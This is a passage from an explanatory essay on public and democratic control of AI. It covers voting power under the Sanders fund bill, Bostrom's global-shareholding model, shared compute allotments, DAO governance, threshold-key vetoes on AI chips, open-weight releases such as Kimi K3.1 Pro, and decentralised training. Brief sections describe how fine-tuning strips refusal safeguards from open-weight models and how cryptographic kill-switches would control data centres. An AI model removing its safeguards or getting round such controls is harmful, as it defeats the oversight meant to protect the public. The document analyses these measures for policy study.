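| Altman's proposal | 5% of each developer | Fund like Alaska's | Undecided | Undecided |
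| Anthropic's pledge | 5%, with possible increases | Anthropic's own subsidiary | Probably nobody | At Anthropic's discretion |

### Half the profits against 50.1% of the votes

Suppose a public fund received half of the ordinary shares in a company with Anthropic's voting structure. The fund would be entitled to half of any dividends but would have only 24.95% of the votes, because the founders' single share carries 50.1% and the ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9%. The founders could outvote the fund on any decision that needed only a simple majority.

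Such a fund could still sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose. Delaware law also generally gives each class of stock a separate vote on charter changes that would worsen its rights, so a holder of half the ordinary shares could block those changes. But the fund could not choose a director, stop a model's release or alter the model's specification.

The Sanders bill would do better than this because it would give the fund half of each class of shares. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share to the fund. The charter assigns 50.1% of the vote to Class F as a whole, so the fund's share would carry 25.05% if the two shares counted equally.

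| Holder | From Class F | From Class A | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund | 25.05% | 24.95% | 50% |
| Founders' company | 25.05% | A small part of the rest | At least 25.05% |
| Everyone else | None | Most of the rest | At most 24.95% |

With half the votes, the fund could block any motion that needed a majority of all votes, such as a merger, but could not pass one alone. Most other shareholder votes count only the shares that are voted, so the fund would have a majority whenever any other shareholder didn't vote. The founders would lose control of the general shareholder vote. At SpaceX, for example, Elon Musk's share of the votes would fall from 79% to 39.5%.

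The fund would find it harder to control the board. The bill would give it a Class T share, alongside the one that Anthropic's trust uses to elect most of the directors. If the two shares had equal votes, the fund could block the trust's candidates but could not elect its own without the trust's agreement.

To give the fund reliable control, Congress would have to make three changes to the bill. It would have to give the fund a majority of the votes, since half of the equity is not quite enough. It would have to add a rule for breaking ties in classes with a single share. And it would have to stop companies from rewriting their voting rules before the tax took effect. A company could, for instance, create a share that carries votes only while a founder holds it. The bill overrides any charter provision that would prevent a company from issuing the shares, but it does not set how many votes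 they carry.

### Selling shares to the world

Sanders's fund would belong to Americans, who make up 4.2% of the world's population. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people everywhere buy shares in the company or companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. These would be ordinary companies, which the host government would regulate but promise not to seize. Bostrom thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this model, and one of his aims is to discourage governments from nationalising AI companies instead.

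Bostrom's example is a listed American company with three classes of stock, all with a claim on profits. Each Class A share has one vote, each Class B share has ten, and each Class C share has a thousand. Anyone may buy Class A shares, but the company could reserve B and C for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allot some C shares to founders. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom hopes this would give China, for example, a reason to race or sabotage less, though he concedes that it would not be enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

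Investors would have to believe that the host would keep its promise even if the company became enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests treaties, overseas holding companies for some of the intellectual property, and data centres spread across several countries. He also describes a technical veto in which, for example, nine countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the American data centres run only while at least four of them keep sending signed messages. At least six countries would then have to stay silent to stop the data centres.

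These protections would work against democratic governments as well as greedy ones. Bostrom wants the host government to renounce nationalisation and confiscatory taxes, so it could not pass anything like the Sanders bill. The government could still ban a product or halt the development of more advanced models. He admits ordinary regulation may be too slow for this, and suggests embedding officials in the company or having a board monitor it continuously. Most of the public's power in his model would therefore come from government oversight, with shareholding as a supplement.

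### What the Gini comparison measures

Bostrom argues that his model would also be fairer than an American national project, and supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. The coefficient is calculated from a curve showing the share of the total held by the poorest 10%, 20% and so on. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is G = 1 − 2B.

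Suppose all Americans own equal shares of a project and nobody else owns any. The curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of the world's people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so B = 0.021 and G = 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a Gini of 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. He starts from the Gini for all wealth, 0.889, and raises it because stock ownership is more concentrated than wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded stock but about 35% of wealth.

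The comparison counts against an American project but not against public ownership in general. When a fraction *p* of humanity owns something equally, the Gini coefficient is G = 1 − *p*, so world stock ownership is about as unequal as a project owned equally by 8 to 10% of people. The United States and the European Union together have nearly 10% of the world's population, so a joint project with equal stakes for all their citizens would spread ownership about as equally as Bostrom's model.

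The Gini coefficient of shareholding is also a poor measure of influence. If 1% of a company's shares were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have 91% of the votes. With a founders' share like Anthropic's, seven people out of eight billion would hold all the power in a majority vote, and the Gini coefficient of influence would be almost exactly 1. It would be slightly lower, at 0.96, for an American project in which citizens had equal power.

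Bostrom doubts that citizens would have equal power over a government AI project. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president. A secret AI project might also put nearly all the influence in a few hands. The Gini coefficient of stakes measures how unequally ownership is divided. It doesn't show whether a government project or public shareholding would spread power more widely, because that depends on who casts the deciding votes.

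Even under one share, one vote, the people who cast the votes are often not the owners. Bostrom notes that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also delegate decisions. But citizens have equal votes and choose representatives for their policies, while investors have influence in proportion to their money and usually choose an index fund for its low fees.

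### Owners who do not vote

People who are given votes may not use them. In *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (2022), Brav, Cain and Zytnick used American voting records to show that individual investors voted only about a third of their shares. A likely reason is that reading a company's proposals can take an evening.

Some fund managers now let investors influence how the fund votes on their behalf. Vanguard lets them choose from a few voting policies, such as following the company board's recommendations or giving more weight to environmental and social issues, so they don't have to study each proposal. About 40,000 people took part in its 2024 trial, a small fraction of those eligible.

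The Sanders commission could offer Americans a similar choice, but much would depend on what happened to the votes of people who did not respond. Suppose the fund held 50% of a company's votes and citizens directed a third of them. If the rest went unused, the public would cast about 17% of the company's votes, and founders with 25% could outvote it. If the fund cast the unused votes in the same proportions as the used ones, it would keep its full 50%, but a small and perhaps unrepresentative group would direct it. The best default is probably for the commission to cast the unused votes itself and publish its reasons.

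A professional public fund does at least vote its shares. Norway's, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, votes at thousands of company meetings a year and publishes its intentions beforehand. In November 2025 it opposed a Tesla pay award for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, but shareholders approved the award with more than 75% of the votes cast. The fund owned little more than 1% of Tesla, so the result is stronger evidence about small stakes than about public ownership, and Altman's 5% would also be a small stake.

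### A regulator that profits from what it regulates

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier object that a public stake would give the state a reason to favour the companies. If the fund gained whenever Nvidia's value rose, they argue, its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Sanders and Schneier expect the government to loosen regulations, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. They suspect this is why some AI billionaires are open to the idea.

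A government that earns money from AI can have a financial reason to regulate it less strictly. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences, so the government now earns money from sales it is supposed to restrict on security grounds. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would spend the fund's annual payout while also writing the laws on AI, and every $100 billion fall in the fund's value would reduce that payout by $5 billion.

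But the alternative they propose, a tax on the energy that data centres use, has a similar problem, because a government that relied on it would earn more as companies built more data centres. The same goes for ordinary taxes on profits. Unlike these taxes, a public stake also brings votes, which the Sanders commission would have to use for goals other than profit.

Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a warning, arguing that its dependence on oil companies has held back climate action. Norway's sovereign wealth fund is weak evidence for this, because its rules generally cap it at 10% of a company's voting shares. The Norwegian state directly owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, which is a better test. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from offshore drilling since 1991, so owning most of Equinor did not prevent it from regulating the industry, but it has also kept opening new areas to exploration.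 Wilkins and Tucker argue that public stakes in companies such as Volkswagen and Renault have limited the movement of jobs abroad. Public owners do seem to protect jobs, but an AI regulator may need to stop a profitable product, which is harder for an owner to do.

### Is it confiscation?

David Sacks, who formerly directed AI policy at the White House, called the Sanders plan "straight up confiscation of property". The US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and $7 trillion of stock would cost more than the federal government collects in a year. The bill avoids compensation by describing the transfer as an excise tax, and Congress has broad powers to tax. But a tax that a company can pay only by handing over half of its stock, along with the voting rights, looks much like a taking. Opponents could also argue that it is a direct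 tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The companies would certainly sue, and could well win.

The moral defence of giving the public shares is that the companies took from the public first. The bill's findings describe AI as a public resource that draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence". Furendal (2024) develops the best version of this argument in *Collective ownership of AI*. An artist whose work trained a model can be paid through a licence, but the data that most people leave online are valuable only in bulk, so Furendal treats them as a commons, like shared land, which the AI companies have enclosed. Thomas Paine argued in the 1790s that people who had lost access to common land were owed compensation, and by the same reasoning the public would be owed compensation for its data.

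One objection is that copying data leaves the original in place. A company that trains on the internet is like one that builds a hydroelectric plant on a stream and lets the water flow on to the next plant. Furendal replies that the first companies got something nobody can get again, because AI-generated text is filling the internet and training on it could make later models worse. This reply is less convincing now, because developers have continued to improve their models since 2024, partly by training them on machine-generated data.

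Even if the argument succeeds, it supports less than the Sanders bill proposes. As Furendal acknowledges, it shows that the companies owe compensation, which a tax could provide without changing who owns them. Paying only Americans would also be hard to justify on this argument, since people all over the world wrote the training data.

### The case from power, and cooperatives

Furendal has three other arguments for collective ownership. First, if AI replaces workers, governments will lose income tax just as more people need support. A dividend from a public fund may be easier to defend politically than a new tax, because recipients are collecting a return on their own property. Second, people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and voters now influence AI companies only through regulation. Third, AI companies may become rich enough to distort the political system, in which case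 nobody could rely on regulation or taxes to restrain them.

He finds this last argument the most convincing, and it is the only one that clearly requires a change in ownership. But a company strong enough to defeat regulation could also defeat a bill to take half its stock. Senator Sanders complained in June that AI companies "have a gun at our heads" because they can spend so much against candidates who oppose them. If the argument is right, the public would have to acquire its stake before the companies became that powerful.

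Critics also worry that collective ownership would slow innovation. Furendal answers that private AI firms have always relied on public research, and that voters should decide the right pace of progress. The second answer is better, because a public that knowingly chose slower progress for more safety would not have made a mistake, although it would have to accept that medical advances would come later.

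A cooperative is owned by its members, without state involvement. Each member usually has one vote however much money they put in, so nobody can buy control. Furendal notes that a cooperative of AI workers would serve those workers but do nothing for the people whose jobs AI replaces. A cooperative of users would reach more people, but it would struggle to raise enough money. To match Anthropic's share sale, a cooperative with ten million members would have to collect $9,350 from each, and outside investors would be reluctant to cover any shortfall without votes. Cooperatives could therefore more plausibly hold data or adapt models others have trained than build the most advanced systems.

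### Publicly built AI

Sanders and Schneier would prefer governments to build their own AI models. Their "AI Public Option" would keep private companies but make them compete with a model that public institutions developed and ran under democratic control. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities and public servants built on public supercomputers with appropriately licensed training data. They consider it far ahead of the leading commercial models in transparency and legal compliance, but concede that it does not seriously compete with them in performance.

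This limits how much pressure it can put on those companies. A town council that needs routine letters translated might well choose Apertus, and a company selling to the council would then have to match its openness. A laboratory looking for new drugs would choose the most capable model it could get. To compete there, a government would have to spend on the scale of the largest companies. Furendal thinks this is possible, citing the Apollo programme. Bostrom thinks an international project would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies, and that it might not keep pace with private developers.

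A state that builds AI also has a conflict of interest, because it would be regulating its own competitors. And the public would still need a way to tell the builders what it wanted. The advantage of a public model is that no founder holds a share that could block changes, so a legislature could order a new specification for the model without having to buy out, tax or sue anyone.

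## Sharing out computing power

Owning shares in an AI company doesn't give a person any claim on its machines. Some proposals would share out compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems) or the right to decide what it is used for.

"Compute democracy" has no settled meaning. It could mean an equal allotment of computing time for each person, a public vote on how to use a shared pool, or a veto that several parties hold over the hardware. These give people different powers, but all depend on someone being able to find, count and withhold the chips.

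### Why compute is a lever

Anyone with a model's weights can copy them, but chips are physical objects and expensive to make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is also quantifiable, and only a few companies can supply it.

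Detection of AI data centres has improved since 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, locates them using satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had estimated that an earlier dataset covered 10–20%. The two datasets are not strictly comparable, but outsiders with no legal powers can now find a large part of the world's AI chips. They can't tell from a satellite image whether a data centre is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

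AI developers often rent their compute, which complicates excluding anyone from it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. The owner of a rented data centre could in principle stop a developer's work much faster than the developer's shareholders could, though the contract would normally forbid this. Governments can also deny foreign countries the best chips, but those countries can make their own. Huawei runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia on its own chips, with about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site.

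Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful output. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its compute grew 2.6-fold. A ration fixed in H100-equivalents would therefore probably do more work each year.

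The supply of compute is still concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. This makes controlling compute effective, but also dangerous in the wrong hands, and Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks. They also point out that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, so controls on large data centres would miss them.

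### An equal share for everyone

In 2024 Sam Altman suggested that "universal basic compute" might one day replace a universal basic income. According to TechSpot, everybody would get a slice of the compute that runs a future model, GPT-7, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. On 30 April 2026 he said in an interview that he believed in universal basic income less strongly than he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He now preferred collective ownership, which could be "in compute or in equities or something else".

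A slice of GPT-7's compute is closer to a prepaid subscription than to a share in the company, since OpenAI would still own the model and its cloud providers would still own the chips. Altman's claim that each recipient would "own like part of the productivity", quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, therefore overstates what they would own. In *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Weeks objects that such private schemes could replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies. A company could shrink an allotment by revising its terms of service, without the public process a legislature must go through to cut a benefit.

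If the world's AI compute were shared equally, each person would get the equivalent of an H100 chip for three and a half minutes a day. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* put the total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, or one for every 411 of the world's 8.3 billion people. The stock has grown since March, and if it kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the daily share would be about six and a half minutes by early December.

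Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the peak speed of an H100 as 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so three and a half minutes allows about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), a model needs roughly two calculations for every weight it uses. Suppose a mid-sized model uses 50 billion weights per token and the chip runs at a tenth of its peak speed. One share would then produce about 416,000 tokens a day, or some 300,000 words, which is more than anyone could read in a day.

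An AI agent working on software would use up the share much faster, especially if it ran on a larger model. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that two years' production of compute could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If that compute ran 100 million agents around the clock, each person's share would be 17 minutes of agent time a day. With two billion cheaper agents, it would be nearly six hours.

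Training a leading model takes far more computing power. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest known training estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, although many of the newest models have no published estimate. The table assumes a 90-day training run with chips running at 30% of their peak speed.

| Goal | H100-equivalents needed | People who would have to pool their whole share |
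|---|---|---|
| Run one H100 continuously | 1 | 411 |
| Repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run | About 204,000 | 84 million |
| Match all the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 716 million |

The last row uses the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That row is a better guide to what a rival developer would need, because OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. Eighty-four million people, about the population of Germany, could supply the chips for one final training run but would have none left for the experiments that make such a run likely to succeed.

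### A say over use, but not over the model

An allotment of computing power lets people choose what to ask an AI but gives them no say in how it is trained. Before anyone could use a share of GPT-7's compute, OpenAI would have chosen the model's training data, written its specification and decided which requests it refuses. Even if a billion people gave it different tasks, its weights would stay the same.

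Equal allotments would still give poorer people more influence as customers, and developers might compete for them. Holders would have more influence if the allotment were for machine time rather than for one company's model, because they could run an open-weight model that someone had altered to suit them. They could also pool their machine time to train a new model. But they would need to agree on a design, hire people to build it and make sure those people followed instructions, and an allotment doesn't help with any of that.

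### What happened to Russia's vouchers

Altman's version allows resale, which makes the allotment useful to someone who has no use for AI. If an hour on an H100 rented for $3, a share of three and a half minutes a day would be worth about $64 a year, and many people would sensibly sell it. Buyers should be easy to find, since Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. AI developers could also outbid most individuals, because 200,000 chips working together can train a model and are worth more than the same chips used in separate three-minute turns.

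Russia's privatisation vouchers show how tradable equal shares can end up with a few holders. From October 1992 the government issued about 148 million vouchers, each with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could exchange them for shares in state companies, place them in an investment fund or sell them. Many sold because prices had risen more than twentyfold that year and they needed cash immediately. Others gave their vouchers to funds they knew little about, some of which collapsed. Most companies also chose a scheme that let their workers and managers buy 51% of the shares cheaply, and managers were well placed to acquire or control the workers' holdings.

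The vouchers were cheap because few people could judge their value, and few expected outside shareholders to have much power. In *Privatizing Russia* (1995), Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who had advised the government, calculated that voucher prices implied a value of under $12 billion for all of Russian industry. That was comparable to the value of a single large American company such as Kellogg.

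Russia's voucher programme was only partly responsible for concentrating ownership. Several of the largest oil and metals companies went to a few bankers through the "loans for shares" auctions, which began in 1995, after the programme had ended. Unlike vouchers, compute allotments would arrive repeatedly, so someone who sold this month's would still get next month's. The greater danger is that people would sell years of future allotments for a lump sum, or pledge them to a lender.

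If a government banned all resale, a farmer with no use for AI would get nothing from their share of computing power, which would sit idle unless an administrator gave it to someone else. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a company could pay people to run its tasks under their own names.

### Voting on a shared pool

A shared pool keeps enough compute together to train a model. Public computing programmes already have such pools. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers computing time after reviewers assess their proposals, so ordinary citizens influence it only through the government they elect. A more democratic programme might let residents vote on how to divide a fifth of the computing time among projects that experts had judged feasible. If the pool were large enough, residents could also vote on what kind of model to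 train and what specification it should follow.

Some online networks already put such decisions to a vote. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members usually have one vote for each digital token they hold. A program on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together, can carry out the result automatically. This makes some decisions more binding than a vote at a company meeting, because no executive has to implement them. But a program can move money or reassign machine time far more easily than it can make a model follow a specification. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) concludes that decentralised governance has "yet to see real adoption" in mainstream AI, so most of the evidence comes from DAOs that run financial services.

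*Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023), by Messias and colleagues, studied two of these, Compound and Uniswap. Ten voters held 58% of the voting power in Compound and 45% in Uniswap. On average, fewer than three voters supplied half of the votes for a Compound proposal. These figures may understate the concentration. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), by Fábrega and colleagues, argues that holders with closely aligned interests act as a single bloc, so counting accounts separately can make an organisation look more decentralised than it is.

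Turnout is low even when the stakes are high. In July 2024 a group of large Compound holders proposed moving about $24 million of its tokens into a scheme they had designed. They won by 682,191 votes to 633,636, so holders of about 13% of Compound's 10 million tokens took part. The group dropped the plan within days, after a public outcry and a negotiated settlement. In 2025 members of Arbitrum, another large DAO, considered lowering the quorum for constitutional changes from 5% of eligible tokens to 4.5%, because it was hard to reach. By comparison, individual investors in American companies vote about a third of their shares.

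Bittensor comes closer to a voted compute pool. It uses its own token to pay people who supply AI models and computing power, and people who hold more of it have more say over who gets paid. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined its 64 active projects and found that both holdings and rewards were highly concentrated. Rewards depended mostly on how much of the token a participant held rather than the quality of their work. Sun runs a competing company, but the payment records are public, so others can check them.

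### One person, one vote

The obvious remedy is to give each person one vote, whatever they own. The organisers must then check that every account belongs to a different person, or someone could open thousands. Worldcoin, a project Altman co-founded, does this by scanning people's irises. TechSpot reported that privacy concerns had led Spain and Portugal to ban it temporarily and Kenya to order it to stop.

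An iris scan shows that a real person enrolled, but somebody else may control the account afterwards. In 2023 news outlets reported a black market for accounts that Worldcoin had verified. *Compressed to 0* (2024), by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, describes a similar failure at Idena, a network that tested whether its members were human by having them solve puzzles at the same time. Operators paid real people to pass the test and took control of their accounts, so a few operators held many votes in a system designed for equal voting.

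People can also sell a single vote and keep the account. In April 2025 someone paid about $10,000 through a vote-selling service to vote with about $6.5 million worth of Arbitrum tokens in a committee election. Secret ballots make buying votes risky in ordinary elections because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. Many blockchain votes are public, and software can withhold payment until the seller votes as agreed. Cryptographers have designed online ballots that hide each voter's choice even from a buyer, but these don't help if the voter has sold the whole account.

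Delegation is the usual answer to low turnout. Members who don't want to study every proposal lend their vote to someone they trust and can take it back. This can concentrate power again, since people often delegate once and forget about it. The best evidence that such concentration need not be harmful comes from Germany's Pirate Party, which let members delegate their votes online. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling and colleagues, 2015) found that a few members gathered great potential power but often voted with the majority and did not fully use that power to change results. However, members of a political party share some aims, and delegates who controlled billions of dollars' worth of compute would face more temptation. Making delegations expire after a year would help, but it would also lower turnout.

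### A shared veto over the hardware

Several parties can also share the power to stop AI chips without agreeing on what to use them for. Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control as a possible way to prevent risky training runs. Bostrom describes one version, in which data centres run only while four of nine countries keep sending signed messages.

The cryptography is reliable and dates from 1979, when Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret so that any chosen number of holders can recover it and fewer learn nothing. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The organiser picks a random line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 3x, and gives the three people its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can draw the line back to x = 0 and find 7. One person alone can't, because every possible secret has a line that passes through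 that person's point. Requiring more than two people takes a more complicated curve. Practical systems use very large numbers, and can let the holders sign an approval together without ever assembling the key.

Choosing how many signatures to require is harder. Suppose each of nine keyholders decides independently, refusing 10% of harmless training runs and 60% of dangerous ones.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the run | Chance of stopping a harmless run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run |
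|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.09% | 73% |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 5% | 97% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 61% | Nearly 100% |

With these invented numbers, seven signatures look best. Real keyholders wouldn't be independent, since allies would tend to refuse together and might all rely on the same mistaken evaluation. The default also matters because communications can fail. If chips need continual approval to run, a failure shuts down everything that depends on them, perhaps including a hospital's AI system. If keyholders must instead act together to switch the chips off, a failure prevents them from stopping a dangerous run.

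The hardware is less ready than the mathematics. Chips would need tamper-resistant parts that work only with valid signatures, and companies have already installed millions of chips without them. Nvidia opposes the idea, arguing in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that a built-in way to disable chips would give hackers and hostile governments a target. Requiring several keys reduces the risk that one thief could shut everything down, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip itself. Data-centre controls would be easier to add, but also easier for the operator to bypass.

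A veto also gives the public little control unless they can choose or dismiss the keyholders. It can block useful training too. Developers often need compute to retrain a faulty model, so keyholders who benefited from the fault could refuse to let them fix it.

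## Giving everyone the model

An allotment of computing power lets people use a model but leaves its maker in charge. An open-weight release ends their dependence on the maker, because anyone can download the model and keep it. Some projects go further and let anyone help train the model.

### What a download transfers

On 4 November 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without telling Moonshot, fine-tune it to behave differently, and give copies to others, though a licence can attach conditions. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the licence for the previous model, Kimi K3, requires some companies that sell access to it to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but lets organisations use it internally. Whoever holds the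 weights also takes over the maker's duties. TechInformed cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that an organisation should decide who monitors an AI agent, and who can stop it, before connecting it to real systems.

Not everyone who may download a model can afford to run it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, all 18 would cost about $470,000 a year. A hospital group could pay this, but a household would have to rent the model from a company that hosts it, and that company could turn the household away or add its own instructions to every conversation.

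A release also ends the developer's power to withdraw or revise the model, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues explained in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and a criminal who profits from a flaw has good reason not to. The public loses this power too, since each holder can direct only their own copy and even a large majority can't revise them all. If a legislature later judged the model too dangerous, it could order websites to stop offering it and punish people for using it, but it couldn't find every copy on a private machine.

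This matters most for safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests largely because its developer trained it to, and someone who has the weights can train that behaviour away. Open-weight models altered this way had almost no safeguards left in a pilot test reported in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point.

### What Moonshot decided before the release

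Since Moonshot could not revise other people's copies after 4 November, it had to make its most important safety decisions earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from that additional training but kept general coding skills.

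To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without them, asking both to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released one 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the restricted model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%. A likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing a program.

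Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The results narrowly fit this aim. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, above the released version of K3.1 Pro and below the unrestricted one. The same release would have failed if the aim had been to make hacking no easier than it was in the summer.

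The people who downloaded the model had no part in choosing between those aims, but they did learn about the choice, because Moonshot published an account of it that Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls unusually frank. Most open-weight developers reveal much less about how they trained their models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

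Holders can therefore inherit decisions they don't know about. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A student in Taipei who downloaded it would own her copy outright, but it would still censor its answers in Chinese until somebody noticed and retrained it.

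### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from the release of the first closed model to match an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. By this measure, the open-weight model K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out. On 3 December it still led the open-weight models, with a score of 337 against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but by then it was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

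The lag has varied without clearly shrinking. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Mozilla estimates an average lag of about four months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer one for hacking and computer security. All these figures compare models that the public can use. Developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the leading companies are further ahead of what anyone can download than these figures show.

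A model three months out of date can translate a council's letters as well as a new one, but a hospital defending its network against attackers who use the newest models may not be able to wait that long. The short lag also limits what control over a closed developer can achieve. If a company's board or a government kept a dangerous ability out of a closed model, an open-weight model might offer it within half a year, unless its developer also left it out.

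### Training a model over the internet

Holders of a finished model can alter it, but they start from what its maker chose. People who trained a model together could in principle make those choices themselves. The main technical obstacle is communication. Chips in a data centre constantly exchange results over very fast links. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI calculates that exchanging results in the simplest way over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years for a model with 671 billion weights.

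The usual solution is to communicate rarely:

1. The organiser publishes the model's design, the training data and a set of starting weights.
2. Each contributor downloads the weights, takes a different portion of the data and trains alone for a while.
3. The contributor works out how far each weight has moved, compresses these changes and uploads them.
4. Software rejects changes that look useless or dishonest and averages the rest.
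5. Everyone adopts the averaged weights and starts the next round.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights whose contributors compressed their updates more than 146-fold. At two bytes per weight, a full update would be 144 gigabytes, and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second would need more than five hours to send it. Compressed 146-fold, the update would take about two minutes.

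Contributors could join and leave freely, whereas earlier projects had accepted only those on an approved list. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) counted about 20 participants, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says more than 70. Both may be right if about 20 took part at any one time. But each participant needed eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B*, which promotes a competing system, fairly objects that almost nobody can join on those terms.

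Pluralis, another developer, made joining much cheaper. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics chips, spent 40 days training its model alongside a few machines that the operator ran. In another public run, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer chips.

| Model | Weights | Who supplied the machines | Who chose the data, the objective and the stopping point |
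|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Volunteers, who generated practice answers | Prime Intellect, starting from a model made by Alibaba |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | Participants in the Psyche network | Nous Research, which planned on 20 trillion tokens |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Paid contributors with eight B200s each | Covenant AI, which used about 1.1 trillion tokens |
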